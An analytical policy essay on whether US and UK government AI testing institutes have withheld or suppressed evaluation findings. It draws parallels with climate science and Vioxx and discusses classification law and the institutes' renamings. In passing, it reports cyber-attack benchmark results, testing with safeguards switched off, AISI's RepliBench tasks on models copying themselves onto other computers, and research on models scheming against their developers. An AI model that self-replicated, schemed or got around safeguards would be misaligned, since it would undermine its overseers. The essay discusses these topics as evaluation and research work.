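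AISI provides the better evidence. In August and September 2026 it published unflattering findings about models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies have continued to work with it. Like CAISI, AISI depends on voluntary access, and it deals with some of the same companies. If company pressure alone explained CAISI's silence, AISI ought to be nearly as quiet. The difference suggests that the larger cause is the American government, or at least CAISI's lack of staff and political backing. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, seems to have reached a similar view. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he addressed his request to the White House's cyber and science chiefs and described the leading AI companies as willing partners in testing.

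This comparison is weakened by the fact that outsiders can see the critical findings AISI published but cannot count any it dropped or toned down. AISI's agreements with companies may also be more generous than CAISI's, in which case the companies could be part of the explanation. Publishing the terms of both sets of agreements would do much to settle this without revealing secrets about any model.

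Companies also take a risk if they withdraw access. Since the export controls on Mythos and Fable, American developers have known that Washington can interfere with their sales, and refusing tests would do little to reassure officials. The three companies that signed in May 2026 had presumably decided that joining was better than staying out. But this leverage belongs to the White House and the Commerce Department, and CAISI's scientists benefit from it only if their superiors want the results.

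### Can anyone else check?

Outside evaluators might provide a check on AI testing similar to the one that rival temperature groups provide in climate science. The best known is METR, a California non-profit that measures how long and complex a task AI models can complete on their own. It publishes its methods and has reported results that companies might have preferred to play down. For unreleased models, though, it too needs the developer's permission. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR, to its credit, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text. It said this was not true of its other reports. NIST's announcements don't include comparable information about CAISI's agreements.

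The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators the companies select. This is a fair complaint about the period before release, when a warning would be most useful, but "entirely" goes too far, since AISI has its own budget and chooses what to test for, and anyone can test a model after release. A second AI evaluator helps less than a second group analyzing temperature records if both evaluators need permission from the same company.

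The European Union has gone further by giving its regulator a legal right to access. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, that cover general-purpose models. It can evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to a model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluator with these powers can write a critical report without risking its access the following year.

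The Commission may evaluate a model only when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the law, or when it is investigating serious risks across the EU. The Act's main duties for developers apply to models on the EU market, so a model still in development, or one that a company uses only internally, may be out of reach. The Commission must also protect trade secrets and has no general duty to publish its findings. The AI Act thus reduces the company's control over the evidence, but the Commission, which also wants AI investment in Europe, decides what to publish. An American official whose finding had disappeared could hope for a European test of the released model, but probably not for a copy of the original result.

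### David Graham and Vioxx

Drug regulation shows how much independent data can help a dissenting official. In 1999 the American company Merck began selling a painkiller called Vioxx. David Graham, a scientist in the drug safety office of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wanted to know whether it caused heart attacks. He and his colleagues studied the records of about 1.4 million patients who had taken Vioxx or similar painkillers. The records came from Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer that also runs hospitals and clinics. Patients on high doses of Vioxx were more than three times as likely to develop serious heart disease as patients taking Celebrex, a rival drug.

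Graham presented the results at a conference in August 2004. That November, he told a Senate committee that his managers had pressed him to change his conclusions. The FDA's leaders disputed his account. Because Kaiser held the patients' records and some of Graham's co-authors worked outside the government, neither Merck nor the FDA could have suppressed the result by denying him access to the data. *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, published the study in January 2005.

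Merck withdrew Vioxx at the end of September 2004 because one of its own trials had found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those taking a placebo. The FDA also had earlier trial data showing a possible danger, since American law makes a company hand over its trial results if it wants approval to sell a drug. The EU now has roughly this kind of compulsory access for AI, but CAISI has nothing like it. Yet even with compulsory access, the FDA's management had been slower than Graham to conclude that the drug was dangerous. The independent Kaiser records let Graham make the case without his managers' agreement.

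An official at CAISI who believed that managers had buried a finding would have no equivalent of Kaiser's patient records. The closest thing is the log of what people asked a model to do and how it responded, which the company that made the model usually keeps. Banks, hospitals and other victims of AI-assisted attacks hold some records of their own, which investigators could use to challenge an official account. But like Kaiser's, those records exist only after people have been exposed to the risk, and pre-deployment evaluation is meant to find the risk before then.

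## When is secrecy about AI test results security, and when is it suppression?

Government testers, like companies, have a reason to keep test results quiet. AISI and CAISI look mainly for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, and a full account of their findings could help an attacker. If testers publish a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards before the company has blocked it, anyone can copy it. A cyber test may expose a web browser flaw that the maker hasn't fixed. In biology, even the test questions are sensitive, because a list of the steps where beginners usually fail, with the model's corrections, is close to a manual.

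Many of the people best able to judge such dangers work in defence and intelligence. AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. In November 2024 CAISI set up a testing taskforce with members from several departments, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks. These partners know things that civilian testers may not, such as which step in making a weapon is hardest. GCHQ officers also need permission to publish anything, unlike NASA scientists, who expect to publish unless there is a reason not to.

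Climate findings are almost never secret, and the few exceptions were secret because of how the military collected the data. During the Cold War, American submarines measured the thickness of Arctic sea ice by sonar, and spy satellites photographed it. The government kept these records secret to hide the submarines' routes and the quality of the cameras. It later released many of the ice measurements and, in 2009, hundreds of satellite images at reduced sharpness. An official who wants to hold back a CAISI report can plausibly claim that releasing it would endanger people, and will sometimes be right, but no official could plausibly have claimed this about James Hansen's temperature figures.

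### The American classification rules

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the rules for classifying information in the United States. Only an official with specific authority may classify information for the first time. The government must own, produce or control the information, which must belong to one of eight categories. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The categories include weapons of mass destruction, weaknesses in infrastructure, and scientific matters relating to national security, so detailed results from AI tests could often qualify.

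The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. Basic scientific research must stay unclassified unless it clearly relates to national security. Each classification must end on a set date or after a set event. The default is ten years, which officials can extend to 25. Employees who hold classified information may challenge its status, and the order forbids retaliation against them for doing so.

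These bans cover most of what "suppression" means here, but they depend on motive, and an official who wants to hide something embarrassing can usually cite a security reason too. In 2011 J. William Leonard, who had once run the federal office that oversees classification, filed a complaint about an NSA document that prosecutors had used against Thomas Drake, a former NSA employee. Leonard argued that the document contained nothing secret and that the officials responsible should face penalties. The oversight office rejected his complaint.

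Such disputes can take decades to settle. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilian engineers, because the plane had carried secret equipment. In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report, which described poor maintenance and gave almost no information about the equipment. An appeals court still refused to reopen the case, reasoning that the Air Force might have meant to protect information about how the aircraft worked more generally.

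### The British rules

Britain has no direct equivalent of the American bans. Its classification markings (Official, Secret and Top Secret) are administrative, and whether a disclosure is a crime under the Official Secrets Act 1989 depends on its subject and the harm it does. But past and present members of the intelligence agencies commit an offence if they disclose anything about security or intelligence that they learned in the job, even if it does no harm. AISI's interim director is therefore still bound by this rule for anything learned at GCHQ.

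Other civil servants, including most AISI staff, commit an offence only if the disclosure concerns a listed subject, such as defence, international relations, intelligence or crime, and causes certain kinds of harm. The provision on crime covers information whose release would probably lead to an offence, so it could apply to a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. It would be much harder to prosecute an official for saying only that a company's safeguards are weak, though the official could still lose their job. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act has no public interest defence, as the House of Lords confirmed in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer. An official who revealed a dangerous detail to expose a cover-up therefore could not argue to a jury that the public benefit outweighed the danger.

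### From the DeepSeek report to the November silence

On 1 May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI tested the model in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading models. An earlier CAISI report had found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, as summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

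On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It makes the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, jointly responsible for testing. They had 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, under nondisclosure rules. The three bodies need only consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

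The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and relies on existing funding. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from a legal policy institute critical of the administration, doubts that the lead agencies can do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff, and the Brennan Center thinks the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. CAISI already had a testing team.

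A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented the order. The report, carried in Hindustan Times, relied on unnamed sources, who said CAISI was still evaluating models internally. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross without confirming or denying the instruction. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that the White House and CAISI did not immediately respond to its requests for comment.

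Five weeks later, on 17 July, CAISI (2026) published another assessment, this time of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It had finished testing the model on 8 July. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its launch, roughly level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from about six months earlier. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), shows that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks from software flaws.

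CAISI and AISI then tested a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The summary in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model's release date as 16 July and describes its weights as still due to be published, by 27 July, so the institutes probably wrote the summary within days of the launch.

The 60 days ended on 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in early August that the administration had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review by September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". Neither the companies nor the government had to publish the results or even confirm who had taken part.

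On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". The AP also reported that Congress had begun asking in August why the reports on AI systems had stopped.

### Did CAISI stop publishing?

Taken literally, the Associated Press statement is too broad. CAISI published two model assessments in July, after the reported instruction, and issued its guidance on AI incidents in October. That month, Scale AI also released DualChem, the chemistry test it had built with CAISI. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and told FedScoop that the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, but those were the company's results, not the government's.

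On 24 November, after the story appeared, CAISI also released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), invites comments until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI.) The draft covers methods and contains no verdict on any company's model.

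The Associated Press was probably describing assessments of named models, which would make its story consistent with the rest of the record. CAISI appears to have published no such assessments since July, and it has not discussed a closed American model in a report of its own since late 2024. The July reports suggest that the June instruction either allowed exceptions for Chinese models or was looser than the Wall Street Journal's sources believed. Exceptions seem more likely, since both July reports concerned Chinese developers. The instruction therefore didn't stop CAISI from publishing entirely, though it may have prolonged the lack of reports on American models, which began earlier.

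### Security, politics or a turf war?

The administration has a reasonable security argument. In June three agencies were starting to define which cyber abilities count as dangerous, and a separate office that kept publishing its own scores could have revealed their thresholds or publicly contradicted them. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says the order is meant to give the government an "early look" at powerful models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the framework on related grounds. It concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret, but argues that officials don't yet have much to hide and that the value of early testing is a head start on offensive and defensive cyber tools, which a government would want to keep private anyway.

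The political explanation is that officials wanted control over unwelcome news. The administration has staked much on American leadership in AI, and a government report that a leading American model has weak safeguards would embarrass both the administration and the model's developer. Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry.

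Some officials gave the Wall Street Journal a simpler explanation, that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing and were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. If so, he may have cared little about what the reports contained. A turf war can leave the public as uninformed as a cover-up, but it isn't suppression as defined here, because nobody is objecting to the content of a finding.

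### Five tests

Outsiders can't read the unpublished results, but they can look at how the officials behaved. No single answer in the table below is decisive.

| Question | An answer that suggests security | An answer that suggests suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Could officials have released a summary? | No, even the main conclusion would help an attacker | Yes, but they withheld that too |
| Is the silence selective? | It follows the danger of the result | It follows the country or company concerned |
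| Who decided? | Someone responsible for judging harm, with recorded reasons | Someone with a stake in the message |
| Is there an end date? | Yes, and officials keep to it | No, or it passes without explanation |
| Can cleared overseers see the results? | Yes, in full | No, or only after a fight |

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report shows that an agency can publish summary results on how well models create cyberattacks without teaching readers how to use them for attacks. The report includes scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI had tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. It kept its biology questions and its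 list of malicious cyber requests private.

AISI went further in July 2026, when it published results for closed American models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.6 Sol performed best, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The US government also had a chance to assess GPT-5.6. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited the model to trusted partners at the government's request, to allow time for assessments. The British public institute described the model's attacking ability in outline, so it is hard to see why the American one could not.

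Two exceptions are reasonable. A summary released before a company fixes a problem could direct attackers to that problem, which justifies delaying the summary for weeks or perhaps months. Publishing the NSA's exact threshold could also encourage developers to train models that score just below it. Neither exception justifies silence about every American model long after its release.

CAISI's silence is clearly selective by country. Both of its July reports were about Chinese models and included American models only for comparison, in which the American models did better. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes publicly described Kimi K3 as able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, once someone directed it and gave it a way in. If officials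 mainly feared giving attackers ideas, this was an odd finding to release, because attackers would soon be able to download the model. A defender of the policy could reply that potential victims need the warning because nobody can recall an open-weight model. That is a sound reason to publish, but it also applies to weaknesses in a closed model that is already on sale.

The selection also has an innocent explanation. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers, so it needed no agreement with Z.ai and had no confidentiality terms to respect. The AI Action Plan had also told CAISI to study Chinese models, and its practice of publishing about them was established well before June. An American open-weight model would be a better comparison, since CAISI could test one without the developer's help. CAISI used OpenAI's gpt-oss for comparison in its 2025 report on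 DeepSeek, but it does not appear to have published a separate report on any American open-weight model. That suggests a preference for reporting on rivals, although such a small team has to choose its subjects. Outsiders have no results to compare across American companies, so they can't tell whether officials also favour some of those companies over others.

The reported decision to stop publication came from Cairncross, a White House policy official, and no one has said publicly that an authorised official examined CAISI's reports and classified them. Classification requires a description of the damage disclosure would cause, a category and an end date, and it can't be used to hide embarrassment. An instruction not to publish has none of these limits. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require the reports to be withheld either. It allows the government to share its assessments with developers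 and researchers "as appropriate", and its secret benchmarking covers only cyber abilities. CAISI's reports also cover mathematics, software engineering and how well models refuse dangerous questions about biology. Cairncross has a proper role in coordinating cyber policy, and a short pause while agencies divided up the work would have been normal, but it is less clear that he was the right person to decide on biology.

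The pause originally had an approximate end because it was supposed to last while officials implemented the order, which set a 1 August deadline for the testing framework. The White House said it met that deadline, yet more than three months later the Associated Press found that CAISI was still silent about models. Officials might argue that implementing the order takes longer than writing a framework, and CAISI's lack of a permanent director may have slowed the work. They do not appear to have said this publicly or set a new date. Formal classification would have given each document an expiry date, even if a distant one.

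The evidence about oversight is the thinnest. The congressional intelligence committees can receive classified briefings, and their members may have seen results that they can't discuss. The public evidence is less reassuring. Senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume, and outsiders who requested records about the framework got little. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages from the White House science office that were almost entirely blacked out. Later, Cairncross's office refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the campaign group Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Neither the redactions nor the refusal shows what officials have told people with security clearance.

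Britain also has an oversight gap. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material, oversees GCHQ, MI5 and MI6. AISI belongs to the science department, whose parliamentary committee doesn't normally see secret documents. If AISI's most serious findings became classified, it isn't clear which members of Parliament could check them. AISI's record of publishing makes the problem less urgent for now.

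On this evidence, security justifies withholding attack details and the NSA's thresholds, and delaying some results. It doesn't explain why CAISI has published no findings of its own since June about any American model's weaknesses, including models that customers have been using for months. But the public evidence doesn't establish suppression, because no document or witness has shown that officials objected to a particular report's contents. The dispute over who controls testing could also explain much of this behaviour. Publishing an outline of one old evaluation of an American model would considerably weaken the case against the administration, with little risk to security.

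### Rod Schoonover's testimony

The kind of suppression that climate scientists faced can also happen inside a security agency. Rod Schoonover was a senior analyst at the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, which analyzes intelligence for American diplomats. In June 2019 the House Intelligence Committee invited him to testify on climate change and national security. In his written statement, he warned that warming could have "possibly catastrophic" effects. The statement contained nothing classified, and his bureau supported it.

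White House officials on the National Security Council staff objected to the scientific section, calling parts of the draft "climate-alarm propaganda" and attacking its reliance on peer-reviewed research. They wanted several pages removed, but the bureau refused. The White House let Schoonover speak at the hearing but did not approve his written statement for the official record. He resigned the following month and described the episode in the *New York Times*.

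The first four tests give a fairly clear result in his case. The whole statement was safe to release, so no one needed a summary. The objections concerned only climate science and came from officials who disagreed with the findings. No one set a later date for giving the committee the statement. The last test matters most here. The intelligence committee was denied the written text even though its job includes reading far more sensitive documents, so secrecy could not have been the reason.

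Schoonover's case was easy to judge largely because the evidence leaked. Journalists obtained the draft with the officials' comments on it, and readers could check the disputed science against published research. He could also describe the dispute without revealing a secret. A CAISI tester's report might concern an unreleased model, tested under confidentiality terms or in a classified facility. The White House's objections could be just as political, but the tester might have no lawful way to show the public the sentence that officials wanted to remove.

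## Did renaming the institutes in 2025 suppress anything?

In 2025, the British and American governments removed "Safety" from the names of their AI institutes within four months of each other. Nobody has identified a report that officials withdrew or rewrote as part of either change, so neither was suppression in the sense used here. But a new name can come with new instructions about what to study, and if experts never study a danger, officials will have no findings about it to suppress.

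### Peter Kyle's announcement

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Earlier that week the American vice president, JD Vance, had told an AI summit in Paris he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle sounded much the same when he said his changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

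AISI's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set four subjects for testing: abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, meaning that people could no longer restrain an AI system. Effects on society included biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation, psychological harm and damage to democracy.

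The renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It gained a team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on studying criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and creating child sexual abuse images. Loss of control remained one of the risks it covered. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

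Ten days later Kyle told Parliament, in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 document. The UK government had also promised at the launch that the institute would explore social harms "like bias and misinformation". The AI Safety Institute later hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal effects, and one of its early tests examined whether a model's career advice varied with the user's background. Kyle's claim was better supported for freedom of speech, which was never one of the listed subjects, though research on disinformation came closest.

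Kyle also wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, and he named two. One of them, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, is a grant competition that began in 2023 with about £400,000. That is less than 1% of AISI's annual budget, although AISI may not have spent much on bias either.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, saw the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. Kyle gave the laboratory the narrower job of helping to assess what frontier models can do in areas of science with both civilian and military uses.

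### Howard Lutnick's statement

In NIST's 2024 announcement of its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the American institute described its purpose as "safe and trustworthy AI innovation". The Trump administration apparently considered keeping part of this language. Before the renaming, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* described a draft press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged.

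On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute never had the power to regulate or censor anyone.

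The table compares the official texts.

| | AISI, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Bias and discrimination; most other effects on society go unmentioned | "Safety" and "trustworthy" as stated aims |
| Kept | Chemical, biological and cyber dangers; safeguards; loss of control | Voluntary testing agreements; guidelines; chemical, biological and cyber dangers |
| Added | A criminal misuse team; closer work with the defence laboratory | Comparisons with foreign rivals; searches for hidden foreign influence in their models; opposition to foreign regulation of American technology |

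Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves room for other risks, but "demonstrable" favours those that testers can already measure. Loss of control was the obvious candidate for exclusion in 2025, because it had not happened and experts disagreed about whether it would.

The duty to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" is unusual for a scientific body. In November 2024 the institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members planned to share research. Representing American companies' interests abroad is a different job, and it conflicts with another duty on Lutnick's list, finding weaknesses in American AI systems. If CAISI reported that a leading American model had poor safeguards, a European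 regulator could use the report to justify stricter rules.

### The research partners' agreement

The government made its most pointed change of wording in a document it never announced. CAISI's outside research partners belong to a consortium that grew to about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. Each member signs a CRADA, a research agreement that can keep joint results confidential.

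In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills they were expected to contribute. The old agreement had encouraged work on discrimination by AI models based on race, gender, age or wealth. In the new one, NIST asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". NIST also dropped references to tools for labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin, and asked one working group for tests that would strengthen America's position in AI.

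The new language echoed an executive order Trump signed in January 2025, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias". By April the directive was reaching government scientists and their partners, according to *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025). Some conservatives already suspected the institute of policing speech. On 7 March, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked NIST for any messages between the institute's staff and consortium members that contained the word "misinformation".

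Outsiders can't tell what difference the revised agreement made. NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Some members may have dropped research on fairness, or members may have been doing little of it before the change.

The consortium dropped "Safety" from its own name in May 2026 (The National, 2026). NIST attributed the change to "newly expanded goals", including the adoption of American AI. Some of the older subjects survived. NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security. Another group, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, will work with the US intelligence services' research agency on ways to deal with misinformation and faulty reasoning, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. The government evidently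 still wants to know about bias and misinformation when they might mislead its own analysts.

NIST also tightened what members may say. Under its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, members may describe their role publicly only in a set paragraph, and they must send drafts of outside articles, such as op-eds, to NIST for review by its press office. The set paragraph keeps companies from advertising a government endorsement, which agencies have good reason to prevent. Reviewing op-eds goes further, because press officers see a member's argument before the public does. The review rule may cover only articles about the consortium, and NIST is not known to have blocked one. Even so, the rule is closer to Environment Canada's media rules than anything in the two renamings.

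### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order entitled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). As far as the law allows, agencies across the executive branch must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes wording that agencies "will not acknowledge" the older terms.

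The order covers websites, letters, reports and policy documents, but not statutes. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, it gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, but it also calls for the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition. Under the order, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

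NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the six duties that Lutnick announced, with only two changes: "SI" replaces "AI", and "NIST staff" replaces references to one of the agency's laboratories. Readers can undo the first change by putting "AI" back, but they couldn't undo Philip Cooney's edits without the original, because changing "will" to "may" made the warming sound less certain.

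The order still makes some warnings harder for experts to write, though it doesn't prevent them. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at practically everything, and the idea is central to many arguments about loss of control. A CAISI scientist who wanted to warn that a company was close to building such a system would first have to explain that the government also uses the word for ordinary chatbots and spam filters.

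### Changing the answer or changing the question

Cooney changed an expert's findings, whereas Kyle left AISI's existing findings alone and told its staff to work on subjects other than bias.

An instruction in the AI Action Plan comes closer to changing experts' conclusions. As the Brookings Institution pointed out, the plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide first published in 2023. NIST's experts had judged these subjects worth including, and the administration ordered the deletions by topic, without first asking whether the experts were wrong. The framework is guidance rather than measurement, and agencies may reasonably revise guidance when policy changes. But deleting a risk because the topic is unwelcome is close to what Cooney did to the Environmental Protection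 Agency's draft report.

Elected governments have a good claim to choose the research questions because they pay for the research and answer to voters for the spending. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. In Britain, AISI had already operated under two earlier names in 2023, the Foundation Model Taskforce and the Frontier AI Taskforce (Center for AI Safety, *National Institutions for AI Safety*). Its original scope, which included bias, was itself a political choice by Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, so Kyle could also choose to remove bias. Jim Secreto, a former official in Biden's Commerce Department, accepted something similar when he told Axios (2025) that Trump and Lutnick might want a change in policy, but would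 do best to keep the nonpartisan technical staff to carry it out.

The trouble with this argument is that changing what researchers study can be the most reliable way to avoid unwelcome findings. In the early 1990s, research funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, linked guns in the home to a higher risk of homicide. In 1996 Congress barred the agency from using its injury prevention money to promote gun control, and redirected the $2.6 million the agency had been spending on firearm research. The law still allowed such research, but the agency funded very little of it for more than 20 years. Although an elected Congress acted openly and nobody edited a study, the public lost evidence it would otherwise have had.

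Congress was reacting to results that some of its members disliked, but no one has identified an AISI or CAISI finding about bias that embarrassed Kyle or Lutnick before they changed the institutes' duties. Both men also announced the changes, and Kyle explained his to Parliament. This makes the renamings easier to accept as ordinary decisions about priorities. The revised partner agreement is harder to defend, because the public learned about it from a journalist and because it changed what outside researchers could contribute as well as what the government would study.

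### NASA's home planet

The closest climate parallel is a change to NASA's mission statement, which from 2002 began "To understand and protect our home planet". In February 2006, soon after the *New York Times* reported Hansen's complaints about the press office, NASA dropped that phrase and adopted a new statement about pioneering the future in space exploration, scientific discovery and aeronautics research. NASA did not draw attention to the change, and the *New York Times* reported it only in July.

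A NASA spokesman said the aim was to match the statement to President Bush's two-year-old plan to send people to the Moon and Mars. Hansen suspected that officials wanted NASA to work on something less troublesome to them. The timing supports his suspicion, but the spokesman's explanation is also plausible because NASA had been moving money towards human spaceflight since 2004.

The change to NASA's mission statement did not alter any temperature figures, and Hansen's institute went on publishing them. NASA's spending on Earth science had already fallen by roughly 30% after inflation since 2000, so most of the cuts came before the wording changed. But scientists lost a statement they could appeal to. Some had cited the old mission in their research proposals, and Hansen had quoted it to explain why he spoke in public about the dangers of warming.

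AISI's mission has changed in a similar way. The mission on the AI Safety Institute's *About us* page was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. On the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, it is now to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That page also lists the institute under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, rather than the science department that set it up. An AISI scientist who wanted to warn the public could have quoted the old mission much as Hansen quoted NASA's. The new mission is to inform governments, so a manager could more easily argue that a private briefing to ministers was enough.

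### Did the names predict the work?

AISI continued to study loss of control after it became the Security Institute. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, 86 tasks that test whether models could copy themselves onto other computers and keep running there. The five models it tested completed many of the steps, but AISI concluded that they were not yet a credible threat. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, with support from partners including Anthropic and Amazon.

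AISI also published doubts about the danger. That July, Summerfield and his colleagues criticised research on whether AI models scheme against their developers, comparing it with studies in the 1960s and 1970s that had overestimated how well apes could learn language. An office that wanted only to alarm people, or only to calm them, would not have published both this paper and RepliBench.

Much of the work on societal effects continued too. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, AISI researchers and academic partners tested how well 19 models could change political opinions in conversations with nearly 77,000 British adults. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. That same month, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* included a survey in which about a third of respondents had used AI for emotional support or companionship. The 2023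 list had included both persuasion and psychological effects, alongside bias. AISI appears to have published little about discrimination since the change, so Kyle's explicit exclusion was a better guide to its work than the word "Security".

CAISI's output followed Lutnick's list fairly closely, as its reports on Chinese models show. For its September 2025 report on DeepSeek, CAISI tested political content and found that the company's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. Lutnick had complained about censorship, but he had also told CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence", which this test did. CAISI does not appear to have published an equivalent test of whether American models favour the American government's version of events.

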